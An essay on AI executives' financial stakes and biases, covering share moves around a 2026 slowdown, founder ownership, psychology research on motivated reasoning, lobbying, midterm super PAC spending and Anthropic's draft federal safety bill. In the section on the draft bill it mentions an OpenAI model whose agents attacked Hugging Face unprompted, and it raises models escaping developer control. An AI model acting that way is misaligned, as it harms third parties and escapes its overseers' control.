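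Nvidia's shares were also falling before the essay came out. Zheng notes that the company was worth $5.55 trillion on 4 September and that its shares lost 8.32% over the next five trading days. The last of those days was 14 September, so the shares had already lost about 5% in the previous four. Some of that earlier loss may have come from the same fear, since Coxon resigned on 8 September, but an event study of that Monday alone can't show whether it did.

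Later events moved Nvidia's shares far more than the slowdown proposal did. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reported that they lost 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, while the Nasdaq lost 17.9%. Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned. When its board reinstated him on 23 November, the shares rose 31.48% in a day and the company gained nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). If Huang still held the same shares, he gained roughly $30 billion, about five times what he had lost on 14 September.

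A better test than talk of a delay came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares were up about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They closed up 15.86% at $106.45, adding $190 billion to the company's value, according to *Anthropic Jumps 16% Even as It Slows AI Development* (Jeong Seung-pil, 2026), a Korean-language report for iNews24. Nvidia rose 1.37% and the Nasdaq 1.45%.

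With the same assumed beta of 1.7, Anthropic's abnormal return was about 13.4% and Nvidia's about −1.1%. Nvidia's abnormal return was also negative in September. If Amodei had sold none of his shares, his stake gained about $3.5 billion on paper that day. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that the delay was a costly sacrifice, or with the assumption that a lab that slows down alone must lose by it.

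But the figure for Anthropic is even less reliable than the one for Nvidia, since nobody can estimate a beta for a share that has traded for only seven days. Jeong suggests that the delay may have made investors trust the company more, but also that some were looking for a bargain after the price dropped below the offer price the week before. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption, which might have persuaded investors that its models were unusually capable. More than half of the day's rise came after the market opened, although Amodei's post was already public by then.

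Nvidia's and Anthropic's shares don't reliably move in opposite directions either. CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) reported that both fell sharply on 24 November. The next day, Anthropic rose while infrastructure shares continued to fall, according to Deutscher's *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (2026).

### What Anthropic's founders own and control

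Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 1.4% of the company. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists their holdings from the S-1. They range from 231.8 million shares for Sam McCandlish, the chief architect, to 244.2 million for Tom Brown, who is in charge of computing. Amodei has 240.6 million. His shares were worth $14.2 billion at the spring funding price and would have been worth about $25.6 billion at the closing price on 30 November. All seven planned to sell some shares in the offering, so their holdings are probably a little smaller now.

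Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If he keeps that promise, he will keep only a fifth of what he gains from a rising share price, which is a serious answer to the charge of greed, though he would still have about $5 billion at the November price. The pledge is a weaker answer to the charge of bias, because someone who plans to give his money to causes he believes in may want as much of it as possible. So far, about 2% of the shares listed under Amodei's name are in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts from which he can't take them back but whose shares he still votes.

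Anthropic's seven founders together own 10% of its shares but have a much larger share of the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company the founders own together, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. The main exception is the board, where a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the directors. Mowshowitz reads the rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

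If Anthropic fails to slow down, Amodei will have much less of an excuse than an executive at an ordinary company, who could say that the law and his investors expect him to put profit first. Anthropic's outside investors can sell their shares and lower the price, but they can't outvote the founders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest and the company's stated mission alongside shareholders' profits.

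### Huang, Zuckerberg, Altman, Musk and Sacks

Huang's stake is much larger than Amodei's. It was worth about $170 billion at Nvidia's closing price on 14 September, and nearly all of it depends on chip sales. His resignation in November didn't end his conflict of interest, because he would still have gained or lost money as the share price changed while he was out of office.

Zuckerberg owned roughly 13% of Meta in 2025 and controlled about 60% of the votes through a special class of shares. Like the founders of Anthropic, he can ignore other shareholders. A slowdown would put a smaller share of his wealth at risk than of Huang's, since most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, which would continue.

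Altman's financial interest is the hardest to assess. He told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received none when the company restructured in October 2025. He apparently had less to gain from OpenAI's share price than a junior engineer with stock. But he has large investments elsewhere, and some would benefit from fast growth in AI, including the fusion company Helion, which agreed in 2023 to sell electricity to Microsoft. And if Cowen is right that the lab chiefs care more about power than money, most of what Altman stands to gain is not financial.

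Musk could gain or lose from a slowdown. He controls SpaceX, which owns xAI and sold shares to the public in June. A slowdown that binds the leading labs could help xAI's Grok models catch up, or hold them back if xAI has to obey the same limits. SpaceX also supplies computing power to Anthropic, which signed deals between May and October 2026 for up to $120.5 billion of it through 2029, according to Forlini. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay in September, and although Anthropic is a rival, its growth now earns SpaceX money.

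Sacks has spent the past two years advising the president on an industry he invests in. US criminal law forbids officials to take part in government matters that affect their finances, unless they receive a waiver. The White House gave Sacks one for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI that June, after he had sold or begun to sell many of his holdings. The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held that November, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules.

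Such a waiver means that the person who appointed the official has judged his remaining financial interest too small to affect his work, not that he has no conflict of interest. The judgement about Sacks covered his earlier White House post and came before the argument over a slowdown began. His remaining stakes could give him a reason to support or oppose a slowdown, depending on which companies they are in, so they explain his opposition to Amodei less neatly than Huang's shares might explain Huang's.

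## Whether a financial stake changes what people believe

Huang's Nvidia shares and Amodei's stake in Anthropic give both men an obvious reason to speak strategically. It is less obvious that money can change what a person sincerely believes. Psychologists and economists have studied this question for decades, but mostly with students, auditors and doctors rather than billionaires.

### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

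Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people can't believe something just because they would like it to be true. Someone who wants a particular conclusion tries to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and he accepts the conclusion only if he finds enough support. The bias arises because he searches his memory for facts and rules that favour what he wants. He doesn't notice that the search is one-sided, so he keeps an "illusion of objectivity". For example, a student who wants to succeed at university may remember more of her past successes than her failures and sincerely conclude that she will do well.

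How much people's wishes can influence their beliefs therefore depends on the evidence. A tobacco executive today would struggle to convince himself that cigarettes are harmless. But distinguished researchers disagree about whether AI is under control, so an AI executive can find support for whichever view he wants to believe. If Kunda is right, motives can strongly influence what people believe about catastrophic risk.

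People who mainly want to be accurate think harder and make fewer of some common mistakes. But Kunda describes experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which motivating people to be accurate improved their judgement if it was done before they saw the evidence, but had no effect if it was done afterwards.

Kunda also had to answer an objection from the 1970s that a self-serving conclusion may seem more plausible to a person because of what he already believed, and not because he wants it to be true. A safety researcher and a chip salesman will probably interpret the same test result differently even if neither cares about money. A selection effect raises the same difficulty, and the cleanest way to avoid it is to assign people's interests at random.

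### One lawsuit seen from two sides

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their co-authors tested whether a stake changes beliefs, using a lawsuit over a road accident. Each participant played either a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 or the driver he was suing. Both sides knew they were reading the same papers about the case, and predicted what a judge would award. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which compares such experiments, reports that in 1993, with 160 participants, the motorcyclists' predictions averaged $14,527 more than the drivers'. The two sides' views of a fair settlement were $17,710 apart.

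Those participants earned nothing for a good prediction, so some of them may just have stayed in character. In 1995 the team paid for accuracy. It told some of the 94 participants which side they were on before they read the papers, and told the others only afterwards. The gap between the two sides' predictions was about $25,000 wider among those told before reading.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. They also reported a self-serving bias about fairness in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and got broadly the same result, although Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the effect was about half as large.

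### Auditors and hired agents

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm. Half the auditors read that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

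The difference is small, but finding any difference is a little surprising. The cases were hypothetical, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The auditors had also recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, so they had good reason to be strict.

The next experiment involved real money, though only a few dollars. The researchers recruited 112 people, mostly in their twenties, and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same report on a company called E-Settle. After advising their clients, the agents privately wrote down what they really thought the company was worth. They received a $3 bonus if their estimate was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and the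 buyers' agents $9.8 million.

The agents knew their role had affected them, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment with the same set-up, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% of them were.

Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay. Some earned a flat fee, some a share of what their client gained, and some whatever future business the client chose to give them. Agents on a flat fee still favoured their client in their private valuations, though they had nothing to gain by it and an incentive not to. The type of pay made no statistically significant difference to private valuations. The researchers concluded that loyalty to a client had biased the agents more than money had.

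Money may still matter, because the experiment had only 56 agents, divided among six groups, and could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The agents also risked no punishment for a bad valuation, whereas a real auditor would.

Moore and colleagues suggest that a person who knows he is arguing for money can more easily keep the argument separate from his beliefs. They base this on a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. Those who received $1 came to like the task more than those who received $20, apparently because $20 was a good enough excuse for saying something untrue.

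Other research does find that money changes opinions. Chen and Gesche (2017) offered some of their 99 participants a commission for recommending a particular investment. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, the commission made people 17 percentage points more likely to choose that investment for themselves, which suggests they didn't think it was a bad one. But Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a larger version of a well-known 2015 experiment on self-serving beliefs and didn't find the effect. If anything, the beliefs leaned slightly the other way.

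### Debaters who came to believe their side

Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether skilled persuaders fool themselves in a setting they care about. They went to four international debating competitions, where the organisers assign each team at random to argue for or against a motion. Topics included immigration, climate change and the regulation of large technology companies. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual claims were to be true, and how likely teams arguing for the motion in other rooms were to win. 473 debaters from 58 countries answered questions on 19 motions.

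Before the debaters learned which side they would argue, the two groups held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by about 7 percentage points on the facts and 6 points on who would win, with each group favouring its assigned side. An hour of listening to the other side didn't close the gap. On the second day of the online tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as straight after the debates. However, the debaters' assigned side had no clear effect on how they divided a small sum between charities just before speaking.

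In the online tournaments, raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on the facts as the others, but just as much on who would win. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side also scored better, so it may be useful to believe what one has to argue.

The effects on the debaters, in standard deviations, were about a fifth of the average in the laboratory experiments. To explain the gap, Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may favour striking results and that experimenters may choose topics that leave plenty of room for bias. The debaters are probably a better guide to how professional persuaders behave, though they argued each side for only about an hour and had no money at stake.

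### Squatters, tobacco and drug trials

A court case in Buenos Aires distributed a financial stake almost at random. Some squatters received legal title to their land while their neighbours did not, because some of the original owners accepted government compensation and others contested it. Rafael Di Tella and colleagues found in 2007 that the new owners held more favourable beliefs about markets. Schwardmann and colleagues think this suggests motivated reasoning, but owning property may also have taught people something about markets.

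Research on industry money usually lacks this element of chance. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with ties to the tobacco industry were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking was harmless. That figure is a ratio of odds, which makes the difference sound larger than it was. About 94% of the reviews by authors with tobacco ties reached that conclusion, compared with 13% of the others, a ratio of about seven.

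This is still a very large difference, and all the authors could read the same medical literature. But tobacco companies chose whom to pay, and they had a strong incentive to choose scientists who already doubted the harm. Some authors may also have written what their sponsor wanted without believing it. Three-quarters of the articles didn't disclose who had funded them, so readers of those articles couldn't take the funding into account.

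The evidence on drugs and medical devices covers many more studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, found that company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked. The review drew on 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021). Standard checks for bias in a trial's methods didn't explain the difference.

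A company may sponsor trials of the drugs it expects to succeed, or compare them with weak alternatives. A smaller finding in the review is therefore the most relevant to executives' opinions, because it concerns what researchers wrote after they had their results. The conclusions of company-sponsored studies were 17% less likely to agree with the studies' own results than those of other studies. That figure comes from only six papers, and the true difference could plausibly be between 2% and 30%.

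More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (2023) reports that 92% of 303 trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. The gap might be wider if the comparison were with trials that had no industry funding, but the same doubts about cause would apply.

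### What mortgage managers did with their own money

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people believed that Wall Street had knowingly sold bad mortgages. To test this, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the homes that about 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation, the business of turning home loans into investments, had bought and sold for themselves. It compared these managers with stock analysts and with lawyers who had no special knowledge of housing.

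The design separates sincere error from deceit because the managers were betting their own money on a closely related question. A manager who told clients that mortgages were safe while expecting a crash would have had good reason to sell his house, or at least not to buy a larger one, whereas a manager who believed what he told clients would have gone on buying. The deceitful manager could have acted on his real view without alarming clients, since they don't usually look up where their banker lives.

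On average, the managers did not sell their homes before the crash or become more cautious between 2004 and 2006. They bought second homes and moved to more expensive ones, according to the study as quoted by the economist Arnold Kling in *Knowledge vs. Incentives*. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the comparison groups. The pattern was stronger in southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York. In a preliminary version of the study, Cheng and colleagues also found that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers.

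Moving house is expensive and families dislike it, so a manager who was only slightly worried might have stayed where he was. That can't explain why others bought second homes. Some senior executives may have known more than the mid-level managers, and an average can hide a few people who saw the crash coming.

The study makes widespread deceit unlikely, but it doesn't show why the managers were wrong. Their bonuses may have encouraged wishful thinking, which Cheng and colleagues discuss, along with groupthink, in a column on the study. Or the business may have attracted people who were already optimistic about housing.

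Repeating this test for catastrophic risk from AI would be difficult. A banker who foresaw the housing crash could protect himself by selling, but no investment pays off if everyone dies. An executive who secretly expected extinction would lose nothing by keeping his shares, so keeping them is weak evidence of what he expects. The method works better for beliefs about ordinary business, such as whether a slowdown will happen.

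### Disclosing a conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest so that listeners can allow for it can make matters worse. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely, and some advisers earned more if the guess was high. Participants who knew about this incentive didn't discount the advice enough, and the advisers who had disclosed it exaggerated more.

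Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the exaggeration. An adviser who has warned the listener may feel morally free to push harder. He may also expect the listener to discount his advice, and exaggerate to compensate. If he says $24 instead of $20 and the listener takes off only $2 more than before, the disclosure has left the listener $2 further from the truth. The same researchers examined both mechanisms in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

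Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found in six experiments that disclosure lowered people's trust in advice but could make them more likely to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser. A newspaper reader is unlikely to feel this obligation to Amodei or Huang, but a legislator who has just had a friendly meeting with one of them might.

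Later work is more favourable to disclosure. Sah and Feiler (2020) list three papers in which it improved the advice. One of them, *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019), reports that disclosure typically reduced bias among financial and medical advisers, whose professional norms are to put clients first. Loewenstein and Sah also found that having to disclose a conflict leads advisers to avoid it when they can, according to *Nothing to declare* (Medical Xpress, 2014). In nearly all the earlier experiments, advisers couldn't avoid the conflict.

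Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, replied that many of the experiments with encouraging results for disclosure were unrealistic. In their view, disclosure works best when an experiment makes it obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying, which is seldom obvious in real life.

AI executives fall between the two groups of advisers. They can avoid part of the conflict by giving up their shares, but they can't run a company without an interest in its success. They also don't belong to an established profession with a duty to put the public first, so the result for doctors may not apply to them. The nearest equivalent is the legal duty of Anthropic's directors to weigh the public interest, though this is probably weaker than a habit learned over years of training.

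Disclosure is still worth having because nobody could study the conflict without it. But readers who know what Huang and Amodei own may not have made the right allowance for it. They may also discount the executives' statements too much, since people in a political dispute already distrust some of the speakers, whereas the listeners in the coin experiment had no such history with their advisers.

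### How far the findings apply to AI executives

No researcher has assigned stakes in AI companies at random. Huang, Amodei and Hinton differ in training, temperament and age as well as in what they own, and each chose his own career. Boards also choose their executives, and Nvidia's would be unlikely to appoint a chief executive who wanted fewer data centres built. So even a perfect match between AI leaders' opinions and their shareholdings could come from selection alone.

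The sums are also far larger than any that experimenters have tried. In the experiments on pay and belief, the effect did not increase steadily with the amount, and in the 1959 experiment the smaller payment changed beliefs more. We can therefore only guess from these experiments whether a $25 billion stake would bias a person more or less than $10 would.

A lab chief also has a very strong incentive to be right about the risk from AI, since he would die in a catastrophe too. Moore and colleagues doubt that such an incentive cancels out a bias, because immediate and certain rewards influence judgement more than distant and uncertain penalties do. An executive's stake in Anthropic is the more immediate incentive, because the company's share price now changes every day and the catastrophe may never come.

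If loyalty matters as much as the E-Settle experiment suggests, giving up money removes only part of the problem. Altman has no shares in OpenAI, and Amodei has promised to give away most of his wealth, but both still spend their working lives arguing for their companies, much as the flat-fee agents argued for their clients. The same applies to staff at advocacy groups that campaign for or against AI, even though they won't get rich from the outcome.

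A financial stake should fairly clearly bias Huang, who gains from chip sales, toward his view that AI is safe enough to need no new laws. Amodei's case is harder to judge because he argues both that AI is very dangerous and that Anthropic should build it. If he is like the debaters, he may be too confident of both. The second belief deserves more suspicion because his company couldn't exist without it, whereas his stake could make him think AI is either more or less dangerous than he otherwise would.

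Amodei was worried about AI before he had a stake in it, so he resembles the people who read the lawsuit papers before learning which side they were on. But much of the evidence he now cites, including the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, appeared after he founded Anthropic, so his stake could still have biased his judgement of that evidence.

Bias of the size found in the debaters would not explain the whole disagreement. Huang puts the chance of doomsday at 0% and Kokotajlo puts it at about 80%, while the debaters' two sides were 7 points apart. Years of arguing for a company might widen such a gap, or the gap might soon stop growing. Nobody knows which, because the longest follow-up in that study was the next day.

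Research on doctors bears more directly on regulation. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that Loewenstein heard staff object to a hospital's new conflict of interest policy and wondered whether the same objections would sound ridiculous if they concerned another field. His team found that doctors showed a self-serving bias when judging policies meant to regulate their own behaviour, and that financial planners showed an even stronger one. AI executives may well judge AI rules with the same bias, whether they oppose regulation altogether or favour a version their company could easily follow.

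These people may all have been honest. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing. An executive's clear sincerity is therefore good evidence that they aren't lying, but weak evidence that they are unbiased.

### What should happen when a stake changes

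Motivated reasoning, strategic speech and selection can each explain why people's opinions match their financial stakes at any one time, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when those stakes change.

| Change | Motivated reasoning | Strategic speech | Selection effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person acquires a stake | Private and public opinions both drift towards it | Public statements change quickly, private opinions don't | No change, because the person already held the opinion |
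| The person gives up the stake | Both may drift back, probably slowly | Public statements can change at once | No change |
| A new law reverses which outcome pays | Both start to drift the other way | Public statements reverse, perhaps before the law takes effect | No change, though the person may leave |
| A company's interests change | Existing staff gradually change their minds | The company's message changes before its staff's opinions do | Staff opinion changes only as people leave and others join |

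Motivated reasoning should also sway people more on vague questions than on precise ones. An executive might worry less about whether AI will ever escape control while still accepting a clear test result that he dislikes. Someone speaking strategically could misstate even the test result, limited only by the risk of being caught.

Real-world changes in financial stakes are hard to interpret, partly because people choose most of them. Coxon left Anthropic because he was already alarmed, so his alarm can't show what losing a stake does to beliefs. An executive who sells his shares and then starts warning about AI risk may have changed his mind before he sold.

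Changes in the value of a stake that nobody chose would be more useful evidence. For example, two engineers with similar opinions might have joined Anthropic a few months apart and received shares now worth very different amounts because the company's valuation rose in between. A researcher could ask many such pairs for confidential forecasts of catastrophic risk and reward accuracy on questions whose answers will later be known. If the wealthier engineers' forecasts had steadily diverged from their colleagues', neither selection nor strategic speech would explain the difference well, since each pair started with similar opinions and nobody else would see their answers.

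## Lobbying, election money and spending on computing

Public records already show what companies do when safety costs them money, whereas confidential forecasts from pairs of engineers would take years to collect. Companies have asked legislators to change particular clauses, funded campaigns for and against candidates and, in 2026, stopped some of their own training runs.

### California's SB 1047

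California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could have sued if a developer failed to take reasonable care and its model helped cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

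OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. He may well have believed this, since fifty sets of state rules would be awkward to follow. But OpenAI risked nothing by asking for a federal law in 2024, when Congress was nowhere near passing one. Musk supported the bill, though it would have applied to xAI. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading labs also asked Governor Newsom to sign it, including some whose employers opposed it.

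In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and stopped the attorney general from punishing companies for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this in August. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it regulated models by size and ignored how people would use them.

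Anthropic said it wanted the second change because nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should judge companies by results. This argument is reasonable for ordinary risks but fits badly with a fear of extinction, since no one could sue afterward. However, the final bill would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop an imminent danger before any harm occurred. The change would also have saved Anthropic money, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more to the company.

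### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which drew on the report by the experts Newsom had appointed after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't make developers liable for a catastrophe, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

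Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. After he signed the law, OpenAI and Meta both spoke well of it. The leading labs already published safety plans of this kind, so Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the law, and the cost of complying can't easily explain OpenAI's reluctance. OpenAI may have worried more about what other states would do next.

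The RAISE Act, which Alex Bores wrote as a member of the New York State Assembly, was stricter at first. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thought it was too broad and worried about its effect on smaller companies, though Anthropic took no formal position.

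Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed the act that December. The final law closely resembles SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It omits the earlier ban on risky releases. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it. Amodei says the $500 million revenue thresholds in both states' laws spare small companies, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute this.

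Labs that want no regulation would have objected to the original RAISE Act because of its fines. Labs that want good regulation would also have objected, since they might reasonably ask who decides which risks are unreasonable. Opposition to one bill is therefore weak evidence of motive, and the laws a company accepts instead are more useful evidence. Both labs accepted laws that require them to publish and report information but don't let anyone stop a release.

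### Federal preemption

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal relief from state AI bills. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety law to replace them. Amodei attacked the ban in the New York Times in June, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Late in the year, supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. When that failed, Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws.

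Amodei's opposition to the ban is some evidence that he wasn't just acting in Anthropic's interest. The ban would have spared the company from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, neither of which was yet law, and opposing it annoyed an administration that later targeted the company. Huang wanted federal preemption, and said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. State AI laws barely affect Nvidia directly, so he was presumably thinking of its customers.

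By late 2026 the argument had changed because newer proposals offered some federal regulation in exchange. Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the new law. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Congress was still debating the question when he wrote.

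### What the companies spend on lobbying

US companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The rounded totals for the last two full years are:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $24.4 million | $26 million |
| Nvidia | $0.6 million | $5 million |
| OpenAI | $1.8 million | $3 million |
| Anthropic | $0.7 million | $3 million |

The lab that asks for regulation spends about as much on lobbying as the lab that Sacks's allies prefer, and Meta spends far more than both. The lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but not its position, so readers can't tell whether it spent money to strengthen a bill or to defeat it. The reports also leave out state lobbying, including lobbying on SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Nvidia increased its spending in a year when it was fighting limits on chip exports.

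### The 2026 midterm elections

Election spending is easier to interpret because each payment supports or opposes somebody. Most of the industry's money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife gave $25 million that year. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Stan calls the network "backed by OpenAI", but the Brockmans gave the money personally.

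Its chief opponent, Public First, supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit arm, more than six times what the company spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections and put $65 million into them.

The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who was running for Congress in New York City. They spent a combined $50.7 million in the primaries, according to The Intercept's analysis of federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Of that, $21.3 million, or 42%, went on supporting or opposing Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the analysis. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, and said afterwards that the spending had helped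 to draw attention to AI. The money may not have decided the result, because Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, his former boss.

Some of Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company whose software US immigration authorities use. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, co-founded Palantir. The donors are unlikely to have objected to the job themselves, so the advertisements are one of the clearest examples of strategic speech in the dispute. They don't show that the donors were insincere in opposing his AI law.

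Leading the Future became more cautious before the general election. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on those races and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to the publication's request for comment.

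The AI groups lost their largest general election bet, on a race in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs at $250 million. Their candidates won the safe races, but most of the money spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. Public First, a group funded by part of the AI industry, called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

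OpenAI says it wants a federal law with independent assessment and incident reporting, but its president, Brockman, paid to defeat the legislator who wrote a state law that requires incident reports. Brockman could answer that he objects only to state laws. Anthropic's donation is consistent with Amodei's public statements, but a company that hoped regulation would burden its rivals could also have made it.

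### The bill that Anthropic wrote

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the labs regularly. The labs could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

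*Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises Politico's report on the bill. Under the bill, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A federal judge would decide whether to stop the model. The bill would override some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting.

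Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about Anthropic's leaked draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thought the draft would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. He also feared that passing it would use up Congress's current willingness to act and prevent anything stronger.

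The draft would have made it hard to stop the OpenAI model whose agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion from that attack, so a government lawyer would have had to persuade a judge that a far larger disaster was both foreseeable and imminent. The draft was most lenient on a regulator's power to delay a release, which is also the part of a safety law that could cost a large lab the most. This supports Hashim's reading that Anthropic's business interests had won.

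The company at first defended the draft as "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June. It had published them alongside Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay in which he complained that politics moves far too slowly for AI. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then said that congressional offices had wanted to see the ideas as a bill. He said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because the ideas in the September essay were too new to turn into legal language. Anthropic also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

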